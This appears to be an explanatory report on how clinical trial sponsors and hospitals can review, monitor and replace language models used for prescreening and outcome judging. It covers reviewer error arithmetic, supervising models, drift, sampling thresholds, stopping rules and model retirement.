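*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

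The medical studies fit this pattern. In the cancer prescreening trial, the staff were better than the AI, and the two together did best. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which the model was better than the doctors, but doctors given access to it mostly didn't benefit. Fifty doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use a language model scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

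Few of the systems in the 2024 analysis were generative. The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI alone in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covering 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it, enough to put the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

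Newer models therefore haven't removed the problem. The average is a poor guide to any one trial task, because results vary greatly between experiments and the tasks tested include creative work as well as decisions. But it is still a reason for sponsors to test the model alone, the staff alone and the two together on the same cases, which the heart failure prescreening trial didn't do.

### Reviewers remove errors and add them

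A simple calculation shows how a review can achieve very little. Take 1,000 outputs, of which 30 are wrong. Reviewers catch and correct 70% of the errors, but they also wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs:

30 × 0.30 = 9 errors missed

970 × 0.02 ≈ 19 errors added

That makes 28 errors, hardly better than the original 30, after someone has read all 1,000 outputs.

The rates are assumptions. A catch rate of 70% is close to the three quarters in the study of heart tracings, but even the very experienced radiologists managed only 45.5%. At a catch rate of 45%, about 36 errors would remain, more than with no review.

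There is less evidence on how often reviewers spoil correct answers. Warren, Venton and Young found that in breast screening, human readers who settled disagreements corrected some of the AI's false alarms but also overruled it on some women whose cancers were detected later. This supports counting both kinds of mistake, but not the specific figure of 2%.

With the same assumed rates, the benefit of review depends heavily on how good the model is:

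| Model's error rate | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Missed in review | Added by review | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| 3% | 30 | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 20 | 23 |

When a model makes few errors, reviewers have little to correct but can still change correct answers to wrong ones. At these rates, review adds more errors than it fixes once the model is wrong less than about 2.8% of the time. A sponsor that switches to a better model should therefore also retest the human review.

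The totals count all errors equally, but some are worse than others. A review that catches a missed liver injury is worth doing even if it introduces 19 slightly wrong dates. In prescreening, removing a name is also riskier than adding one, because a wrongly excluded patient is rarely noticed. The hospital could therefore let reviewers add names freely but require a second opinion before they remove one.

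### Does a second check help?

A second reviewer who catches half of errors on average would reduce the nine missed errors to four or five if the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, but all nine would remain if both miss the same cases, perhaps because the chart is misleading.

Doctors reading separately seem to miss different cases. *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification* compared ChatGPT-4.0 with doctors at finding candidates for breast cancer trials among 124 patient registrations. The doctors varied widely in how many suitable patients each found, but between them they found 18 of the 19. The near-identical grades in Gallifant and colleagues' study suggest that two reviewers are much less independent when both have seen the model's answer. A second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the model's output or the first reviewer's decision.

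The second reviewer can also change correct answers to wrong ones. If they check all 1,000 outputs, catch half of the 28 errors and wrongly change another 2% of the correct outputs, the number of errors rises to about 34, which is more than the model makes without any review.

A second reviewer would have far less work if they checked only the roughly 40 outputs that the first reviewer changed, 21 rightly and 19 wrongly. If they reject 80% of the bad changes and 10% of the good ones, about 15 errors remain: nine that the first reviewer missed, four bad changes that the second reviewer accepted and two good corrections that they undid. This halves the original number of errors with about 40 extra checks, though again only if the assumed rates are about right.

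### Letting software choose what people read

The Duke participants' proposals need a way to pick out doubtful outputs. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes a workflow that does this and asks the investigator only about ambiguous patients. The paper also cites another study in which human feedback raised a system's accuracy from 88.0% to 92.7%.

A supervising model is a second model that reads the main model's output and flags likely errors. Gallifant and colleagues used something similar in their system, which ran the detection and grading steps three times and had a judge model settle disagreements. On old notes, this raised the combined score for sensitivity and precision in detecting current side effects from 0.78 to 0.92, and raised the cost from about one cent to two cents per note. The comparison version had neither the repeated runs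 nor the judge, so the gain can't be credited to the judge alone.

Ratings from other models may also help people review a model's advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 trained doctors reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from other families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

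This is the best evidence here that a warning can reduce automation bias, but using planted errors may make the method look more effective than it is. The three rating models are less likely to share an error that a researcher inserted than one that a model makes naturally, for example because all three learned the same outdated guideline. If they shared the error, the light would be green and the doctor would have even less reason to check.

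Vaccaro and colleagues give a similar warning about their own 2026 analysis, in which AI agents screened 15,495 records and extracted the data. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an agent from another model family check more.

Selective review can still leave fewer errors than full review. Suppose a supervising model flags 100 of the 1,000 outputs, including 24 of the 30 that are wrong. Reviewers who correct and introduce errors at the same rates as before fix 17 of the 24 and wrongly change one or two of the 76 correct outputs. Including the six errors the model missed, about 15 remain, compared with 28 after full review. Selective review does better mainly because reviewers see fewer correct outputs that they could wrongly change.

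If reviewers introduce errors into only 0.2% of the correct outputs instead of 2%, full review leaves about 11 errors and selective review about 13. The choice between them therefore depends partly on this rate, which hospitals rarely measure, and on how many errors the supervising model misses and how serious they are. When the error is a missed life-threatening reaction, even a small chance that nobody reviews the output may be too high.

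The Duke participants themselves warned that models that supervise other models add complexity, can make a system more fragile and need research of their own. If an update makes the supervising model less sensitive, it flags fewer outputs, and the main model appears to have improved. Staff therefore need to keep reading a sample of the outputs it passes, as they would with a model used as a judge.

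### Making the review itself better

A reviewer who writes down an answer before seeing the model's can't simply copy it. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for judging first, which is not the same as considering the two together. Judging first also loses most of the time the model saves, so it makes more sense for endpoint adjudication than for routine coding. It could also worsen confirmation bias if reviewers become attached to their first answer.

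Links to the source record are easier to justify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. Staff in Gallifant and colleagues' study valued the highlighted passages, which let them check an answer without rereading the whole note. But everyone who had the model's help also had the highlighting, so the study doesn't show how much the highlighting contributed.

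A link is different from an explanation of the model's reasoning, and the evidence on explanations is mixed. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations. But AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which clinicians with a biased model were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, which was not a significant improvement. Links can also miss relevant text. For example, a highlighted sentence may show that a patient was taking a drug in March, while a note that the drug was stopped in April isn't highlighted. Reviewers looking for omissions still have to read the text that isn't highlighted.

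A sponsor can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting wrong outputs in the review queue. Airport security does something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a sponsor planted 60 errors over several months and reviewers caught 42, their catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 80%. The sponsor could also include outputs known to be correct and measure how many the reviewers make wrong. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, and the software has to remove them before they reach the trial database or anyone acts on them.

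The experiments with doctors show that planted errors can be used to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. The experiments weren't designed to test whether planting errors regularly makes reviewers more careful, so a sponsor that wants that benefit should check whether the catch rate rises.

How much work a reviewer can take on depends on how long each check takes. At four minutes a note, a reviewer can check 90 notes in six hours. A queue of 300 would leave 72 seconds for each. Some systems aim for even less time. MDLinx's *Inside the shift* reports that one at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, cut manual review from 20 minutes to 43 seconds per patient. That may be enough if the software directs the reviewer to one unresolved question, but not if the reviewer has to look for whatever the software missed.

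According to an editorial quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, time pressure is likely to worsen automation bias. This is a plausible prediction, not a measured result. A sponsor could test how many outputs its own reviewers can check reliably by planting errors and comparing the share they catch at 50, 100 and 200 outputs a day.

Double review is probably best kept for hard or important cases. In *Building a Safe and Transparent Workflow*, Frutuoso (2025) proposes that two people check critical claims and numerical results, and that someone reread the original sources for claims about a trial's primary outcomes. Frutuoso has not tested this proposal. The breast cancer results support using two readers who work separately, but their combined list includes both readers' false alarms, so someone has to settle the disagreements.

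Staff may do better to answer some questions without the model. In the cancer prescreening trial, AI help improved accuracy on biomarkers and reduced it on performance status, so staff could use the tool for biomarkers and judge performance status themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work in this way, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so the division may not have been the cause.

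## How is a model watched once the trial is running?

Someone has to keep measuring the model's error rate during the trial, because a reviewer who checks one output learns only whether that output is wrong, not whether the model makes more mistakes than it did six months ago. Earlier test results can stop applying because of drift, which is a change in either the model's behavior or the text it is given.

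| What changes | Example | Who usually knows first |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's model | A new version misreads dates that the old one handled | The supplier |
| The prompt | Someone rewords a criterion to fix one error and causes another | The trial team |
| Document templates | The hospital moves the drug list to a different part of its notes | The hospital's IT staff |
| The protocol | An amendment changes how recent a heart attack may be | The sponsor |
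| Sites and languages | A new site writes its notes in Portuguese | The sponsor |
| Staff habits | Nurses check the model's answers faster than they used to | Often nobody |

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides monitoring between developers, who track drift in the model, and the organisations that use it, which watch how safely it fits into clinical work. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends distinguishing supplier updates from local changes because they may need different checks.

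*Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* uses the term "service drift" for changes a supplier makes without announcing them. The differences between versions can be large. In 2023, *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis* compared two versions of GPT-4 on the same 75 or so written cases. The older version got 29 diagnoses right and the newer one got 19.

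Newer versions can also do better. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* reports that GPT-4's score on multiple-choice questions for UK doctors rose from 88.0% to 93.7% between June 2023 and December 2024. Sometimes one skill improves while another gets worse. *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease* retested ChatGPT-4 over 180 days. The model's score on 51 yes-or-no questions rose from 47 to 50, but its multiple-choice score ended lower than it started.

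Fixing the version prevents much of this. The hospital's software requests the model by its dated name, not by a general name that the supplier can redirect to a newer model. Other things may still change, because the supplier also runs the computers and software around the model. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a piece of code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change to the infrastructure was the cause, but the check was small and manual, and ordinary variation between runs could also explain one failure.

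### Why a change halfway through matters more in a trial

Updating a model during a trial, even to a more accurate version, complicates the results if the model helps to judge outcomes, because the trial then measures its early and late participants differently. In ordinary care, a more accurate version helps later patients.

The closest evidence comes from essay marking. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays. In every pair, the two models differed in how harshly they marked. An agreement score, on which 1 is perfect, rose by 0.025–0.059 from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by 0.090–0.128 from 4.5 to 4.6. A sponsor therefore can't assume that the next update will change agreement in the same direction as the last. Judging hospital stays is a different task, but it also requires a model to apply written rules to free text.

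How a change of model version affects a trial depends on the trial's design. For example, if a treatment does nothing, 20% of patients in both arms might have a heart attack. If the old version finds 90% of the heart attacks and the new one finds 70%, the recorded rate drops from 18% to 14%. When both arms recruit equally throughout, the drop is the same in each and the comparison stays fair, but the people monitoring the trial's safety might still conclude that participants were getting healthier.

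Some trials change the allocation partway, to give more patients the treatment that looks promising. Say each arm has 500 patients under the old version, and then 250 join the control arm and 750 the treated arm under the new one:

Control: (90 + 35) / 750 = 16.7%

Treated: (90 + 105) / 1,250 = 15.6%

The useless treatment now appears to prevent about one heart attack per 100 patients. A statistician can remove this false benefit by comparing the arms separately within each model version, but only if the database records which version classified each outcome. This correction is impossible in a trial without a control arm. If researchers compare participants' symptoms before and after treatment, and the later version rates the same symptoms as less severe, the drug will seem to work.

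### Checking a random sample

Once the version is fixed, the basic routine is to draw a random sample of outputs every month and compare each one with the source record. If the model is wrong in a proportion p of its outputs, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At an error rate of 1%, checkers who recognise every error they see have a 63% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100, and a 95% chance in a sample of 300. If they catch 70% of errors, roughly as in the study of heart tracings, these chances fall to 50% and 88%.

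Finding one error doesn't show that anything has changed, because a model that has always been wrong 1% of the time will produce an error in most samples of 100. The team needs to know how many errors would be unusual. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting both a warning threshold and a stop threshold. For a monthly sample of 100, a team might choose three errors for a warning and five for a stop:

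| Errors in the sample | Chance if the true rate is still 1% | Chance if it has risen to 3% | Chance if it has risen to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more: investigate | 8% | 58% | 88% |
| 5 or more: stop | 0.3% | 18% | 56% |

Over two years, a model that never changed would cause about two false warnings and have an 8% chance of causing a false stop. That seems acceptable, but the stop rule is slow to detect smaller increases. If the true rate rose to 3%, the rule would miss the increase in four months out of five, so the team can't ignore the warnings.

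A sensible plan also has a rule for the worst errors, so that the model is stopped if it misses even one life-threatening reaction, whatever its monthly error rate.

The team should also calculate rates by site and by patient group, although each rate will then be based on fewer checks. In a trial with 40 sites, 300 checks give seven or eight per site. If the model is wrong 10% of the time at one site, eight checks have only a 57% chance of including an error. The team can combine several months of results for established sites and check many more outputs at new ones. At the same error rate, checking the first 30 outputs from the site with Portuguese notes would raise the chance of including an error to 96%.

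### Including the patients the model ruled out

When a model prescreens patients, half of the routine monitoring has to cover the patients it rejects, who never appear on anyone's list. For example, a hospital might screen 1,000 patients a month, of whom 100 are eligible, with a model that correctly rules out 90% of the ineligible patients. If the model misses five eligible patients, they make up 0.6% of those it rejects. If its misses quadruple to 20, they still make up only 2.4%.

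A random sample of 100 rejected charts has a 46% chance of including at least one missed patient in the first situation and a 91% chance in the second. One missed patient is therefore not alarming, but several in a month, or one in nearly every month, would be. At ten minutes a chart, reviewing the sample takes about 17 hours a month. A small site could instead pool its results over a quarter, but it would notice a decline later.

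### Stopping, and going back to manual work

The plan should name a person to enforce the written thresholds and a deputy to cover holidays. The named person should be able to switch the model off at once, without waiting for a committee, and shouldn't have a bonus that depends on recruitment.

After a stop, the team should find the precise cause before changing the prompt and restarting. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises this, and also advises repeating every test done before deployment once the system has been changed, which here includes the frozen test set. The team also has to deal with the outputs that the model produced before anyone noticed the problem. If the June sample looked normal and the July sample triggered a stop, every output since the June sample is suspect, and staff should recheck at least those that affected participants' safety or the trial's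 outcomes.

Meanwhile, staff have to do the work by hand. A hospital that screens 1,000 charts a month would need about 167 staff hours, which it may no longer have. Safety reports can't wait a few weeks the way recruitment can, so the plan should specify which tasks get the available staff.

Staff may also be out of practice. Kellogg and colleagues warn that this makes it difficult to take a failing model offline, and they suggest having professionals regularly do important tasks without AI. A trial site could have staff screen a few dozen charts by hand each month without seeing the model's answers, which would keep them in practice and add to the monthly sample.

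### Tool by tool, or by shared capability?

A hospital may use the same model to match patients to trials, fill in a registry and code diagnoses. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that the hospital should monitor these uses as one group, because all three depend on extracting information from text. Their other groups include summarising, simplifying, translating and clinical reasoning.

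They argue, in part, that language models don't go out of date the way older medical AI does. A sepsis model trained on one hospital's patients is expected to get worse as those patients change. A language model isn't trained for one task in one population, so its behaviour depends more on things like the prompt, the surrounding software and how current its knowledge is. They also think that a hospital with hundreds of uses for language models can't monitor each one separately, and that doing so would miss faults that several tools share.

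In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model in three tools, which write discharge summaries, visit notes and instructions for patients. Each tool occasionally leaves something out, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. Pooling the reports from all three shows that the omissions happen when the input is very long, and one change to how the software prepares the text fixes all three tools.

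Pooling checks across tools makes a shared fault easier to detect. With three tools and 100 checks each, a warning threshold of six errors in the pooled 300 checks has the same 8% risk of a false alarm as a threshold of three errors in 100 for one tool. If all three tools' error rates rise from 1% to 3%, the pooled check raises a warning 89% of the time, compared with 58% for one tool on its own. But if only one tool gets worse, the pooled check raises a warning only about 38% of the time, because the other two tools' error rates stay at 1%.

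Many local changes in a trial affect only one tool. For example, a protocol amendment may disrupt prescreening without affecting the registry. It would therefore be better to collect results by tool, as usual, and add a pooled count to look for shared faults.

No data support the proposal yet. The version that Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) published in May still relies on the imaginary hospital, and they state that the study generated and analysed no datasets. They also concede that very high-risk uses will probably need their own monitoring. Endpoint adjudication would be an obvious candidate.

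For routine use, Kellogg and colleagues suggest two levels of checking. Software and judge models would screen outputs often, and people would review the flagged ones. People would also have to check the judge models periodically.

### A list presented to FDA's advisers

FDA hosts slides with a shorter list of things to monitor. They are not agency policy. Bitterman (2024), in *Safety from the Systems to Patient Levels*, presented them to the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee on 20 November 2024. Danielle Bitterman is a radiation oncologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. She is also a co-author of Kellogg and colleagues' paper, so the two are not independent support for each other. Her list recommends:

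- rerunning locked, up-to-date test sets and red-teaming prompts
- recording prompt versions and checking how far small changes in the input alter the output
- auditing queries and flagged outputs
- watching for uses that nobody planned
- testing against current benchmarks, languages and variations in input
- measuring broad shifts in the output and in the time people spend overseeing it

The last item takes little effort to track and could serve as an early warning. If a prescreening model normally lists 20% of patients and this week lists 12%, either the model or the patients have changed, though staff can't tell which from the number alone. Review time is one of the few measures that would reveal the change in staff habits. *From model failure to system harm* notes that staff accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat, and a site could watch for something similar in its own logs.

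The slides don't give sample sizes or thresholds, or say who can stop the model.

### When the supplier retires the model

Fixing the version works only while the supplier still offers it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the equivalent page from OpenAI give these dates:

| Model version | Date in its name | Notice given | Shutdown | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
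| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |

A trial that recruits for two years and follows participants for three more would outlast every one of these models. If the trial started using Claude Opus 4.1 on the date in the model's name, and each replacement also lasted a year, it would use five models. Cloud companies that sell the same models may set different retirement dates.

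Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. OpenAI generally promises six months for its main models, unless safety or compliance requires less, but its page lists three months for this GPT-4o version. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for continued access. Versions that customers have fine-tuned are retired along with the original model. After the shutdown date, requests to the old model fail.

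A team that changes models may also be unable to keep its old settings. Newer Claude models reject the usual controls for randomness, so a team that validated its old model with the randomness turned down can't use that setting with them.

Suppose a heart failure trial uses a model to classify hospital stays, and the supplier gives 60 days' notice that it will replace the model with a new version. While both versions are available, the team runs them on the same 300 stays, using the notes as they stood at the time. The versions disagree on 24 stays. Experts then read the notes for those 24 without knowing which version gave which answer or which treatment the patient received.

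They side with the new version on 16 stays and the old one on eight, so the new version is more accurate. But of the 24 stays on which the versions disagreed, the new version counted 20 as heart failure and the old version counted only the other four. The new version therefore counts 16 more events per 300 stays. If the trial simply switched versions, heart failure would seem to become more common among later participants.

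As with the frozen test set, an average score would hide such disagreements. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) studied updates within two model families and found that performance got worse in 22.9% of the prompt-requirement combinations it examined. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt didn't state. Prompt writers should therefore specify what to do when two notes conflict, even if the current model already handles this well. But models follow each requirement less reliably when the list is very long.

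*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) searched for signals that identify the cases a new version gets wrong but the old version got right. No single signal worked across the updates it tested, so there is no reliable substitute for running both versions.

### Redoing the earlier outputs

In the heart failure example, the team should probably rerun all the earlier stays. If there are 900 and the versions again disagree on 8%, the experts will have about 72 to read. The computing is cheap. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested seven versions of a system that turns recorded consultations into chart updates. Each version produced about 8,200 notes from 823 cases, for about $3,600. The 20 clinicians spent 919 hours writing the scoring criteria, but they had to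 do this only once.

In their results, three rounds of changes to prompts and output format left the median score at about 84%, but moving to newer models raised it to about 95%. In a trial, an increase that large would be a good reason to redo earlier work.

Other uses don't require past work to be redone when a better model comes out. Staff don't have to redraft meeting notes, and they have already checked the eligibility of enrolled participants. But if the trial is still recruiting, a hospital might run the new version on patients the old one rejected.

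The sponsor should decide which model version's outputs to use before anyone compares the new results between the trial arms. Otherwise it could choose the version that makes its drug look better, or appear to have done so. The sponsor should record both version names, the charts used, every disagreement and how the experts resolved it, who made the decision, and why. If it keeps the earlier outputs, it should also record how the statisticians will account for the change in version.

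A trial may not be able to return to an older version of its model, and doing so can introduce errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which studied models that judge search results, found that reverting after a successful upgrade could lose more correct answers than upgrading had. A trial that wants a dependable fallback needs either an open model that it stores itself or people who can do the model's work.

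### Has monitoring caught a real decline?

There are very few published examples of monitoring medical language models, and apparently none from a clinical trial's own operations. The clearest is in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025), which describes how a health system introduced and monitored software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, before a randomised trial of it. During the preparatory phase, the accuracy of diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35%. It recovered after the team introduced a new note template and trained the doctors. This suggests that the problem lay at least partly in how the tool fitted into the clinic, and keeping the same model version would not have prevented that.

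Shah and colleagues also report that clinicians sent 107 comments over three months of live use, and that the share reporting errors fell from 79% to 30%. One clinician found that the system had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own, and the team changed the prompt and the speech recognition. Because the percentages describe the comments rather than the notes, they would also fall if clinicians got used to a fault or gave up reporting it. Several of the authors work for Canvas Medical, which makes the system.

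Researchers found the drop from 29 to 19 correct diagnoses in a retest, not through a clinic's monitoring. Older kinds of medical AI provide a little more evidence. *From model failure to system harm* cites a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose alerts became less reliable over time, with more false positives.

Few organisations seem to be looking for declines, so the shortage of examples doesn't mean that they are rare. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* found few recent reports of such monitoring in operation. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), from a London hospital, says guidance on how to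 do it is limited.
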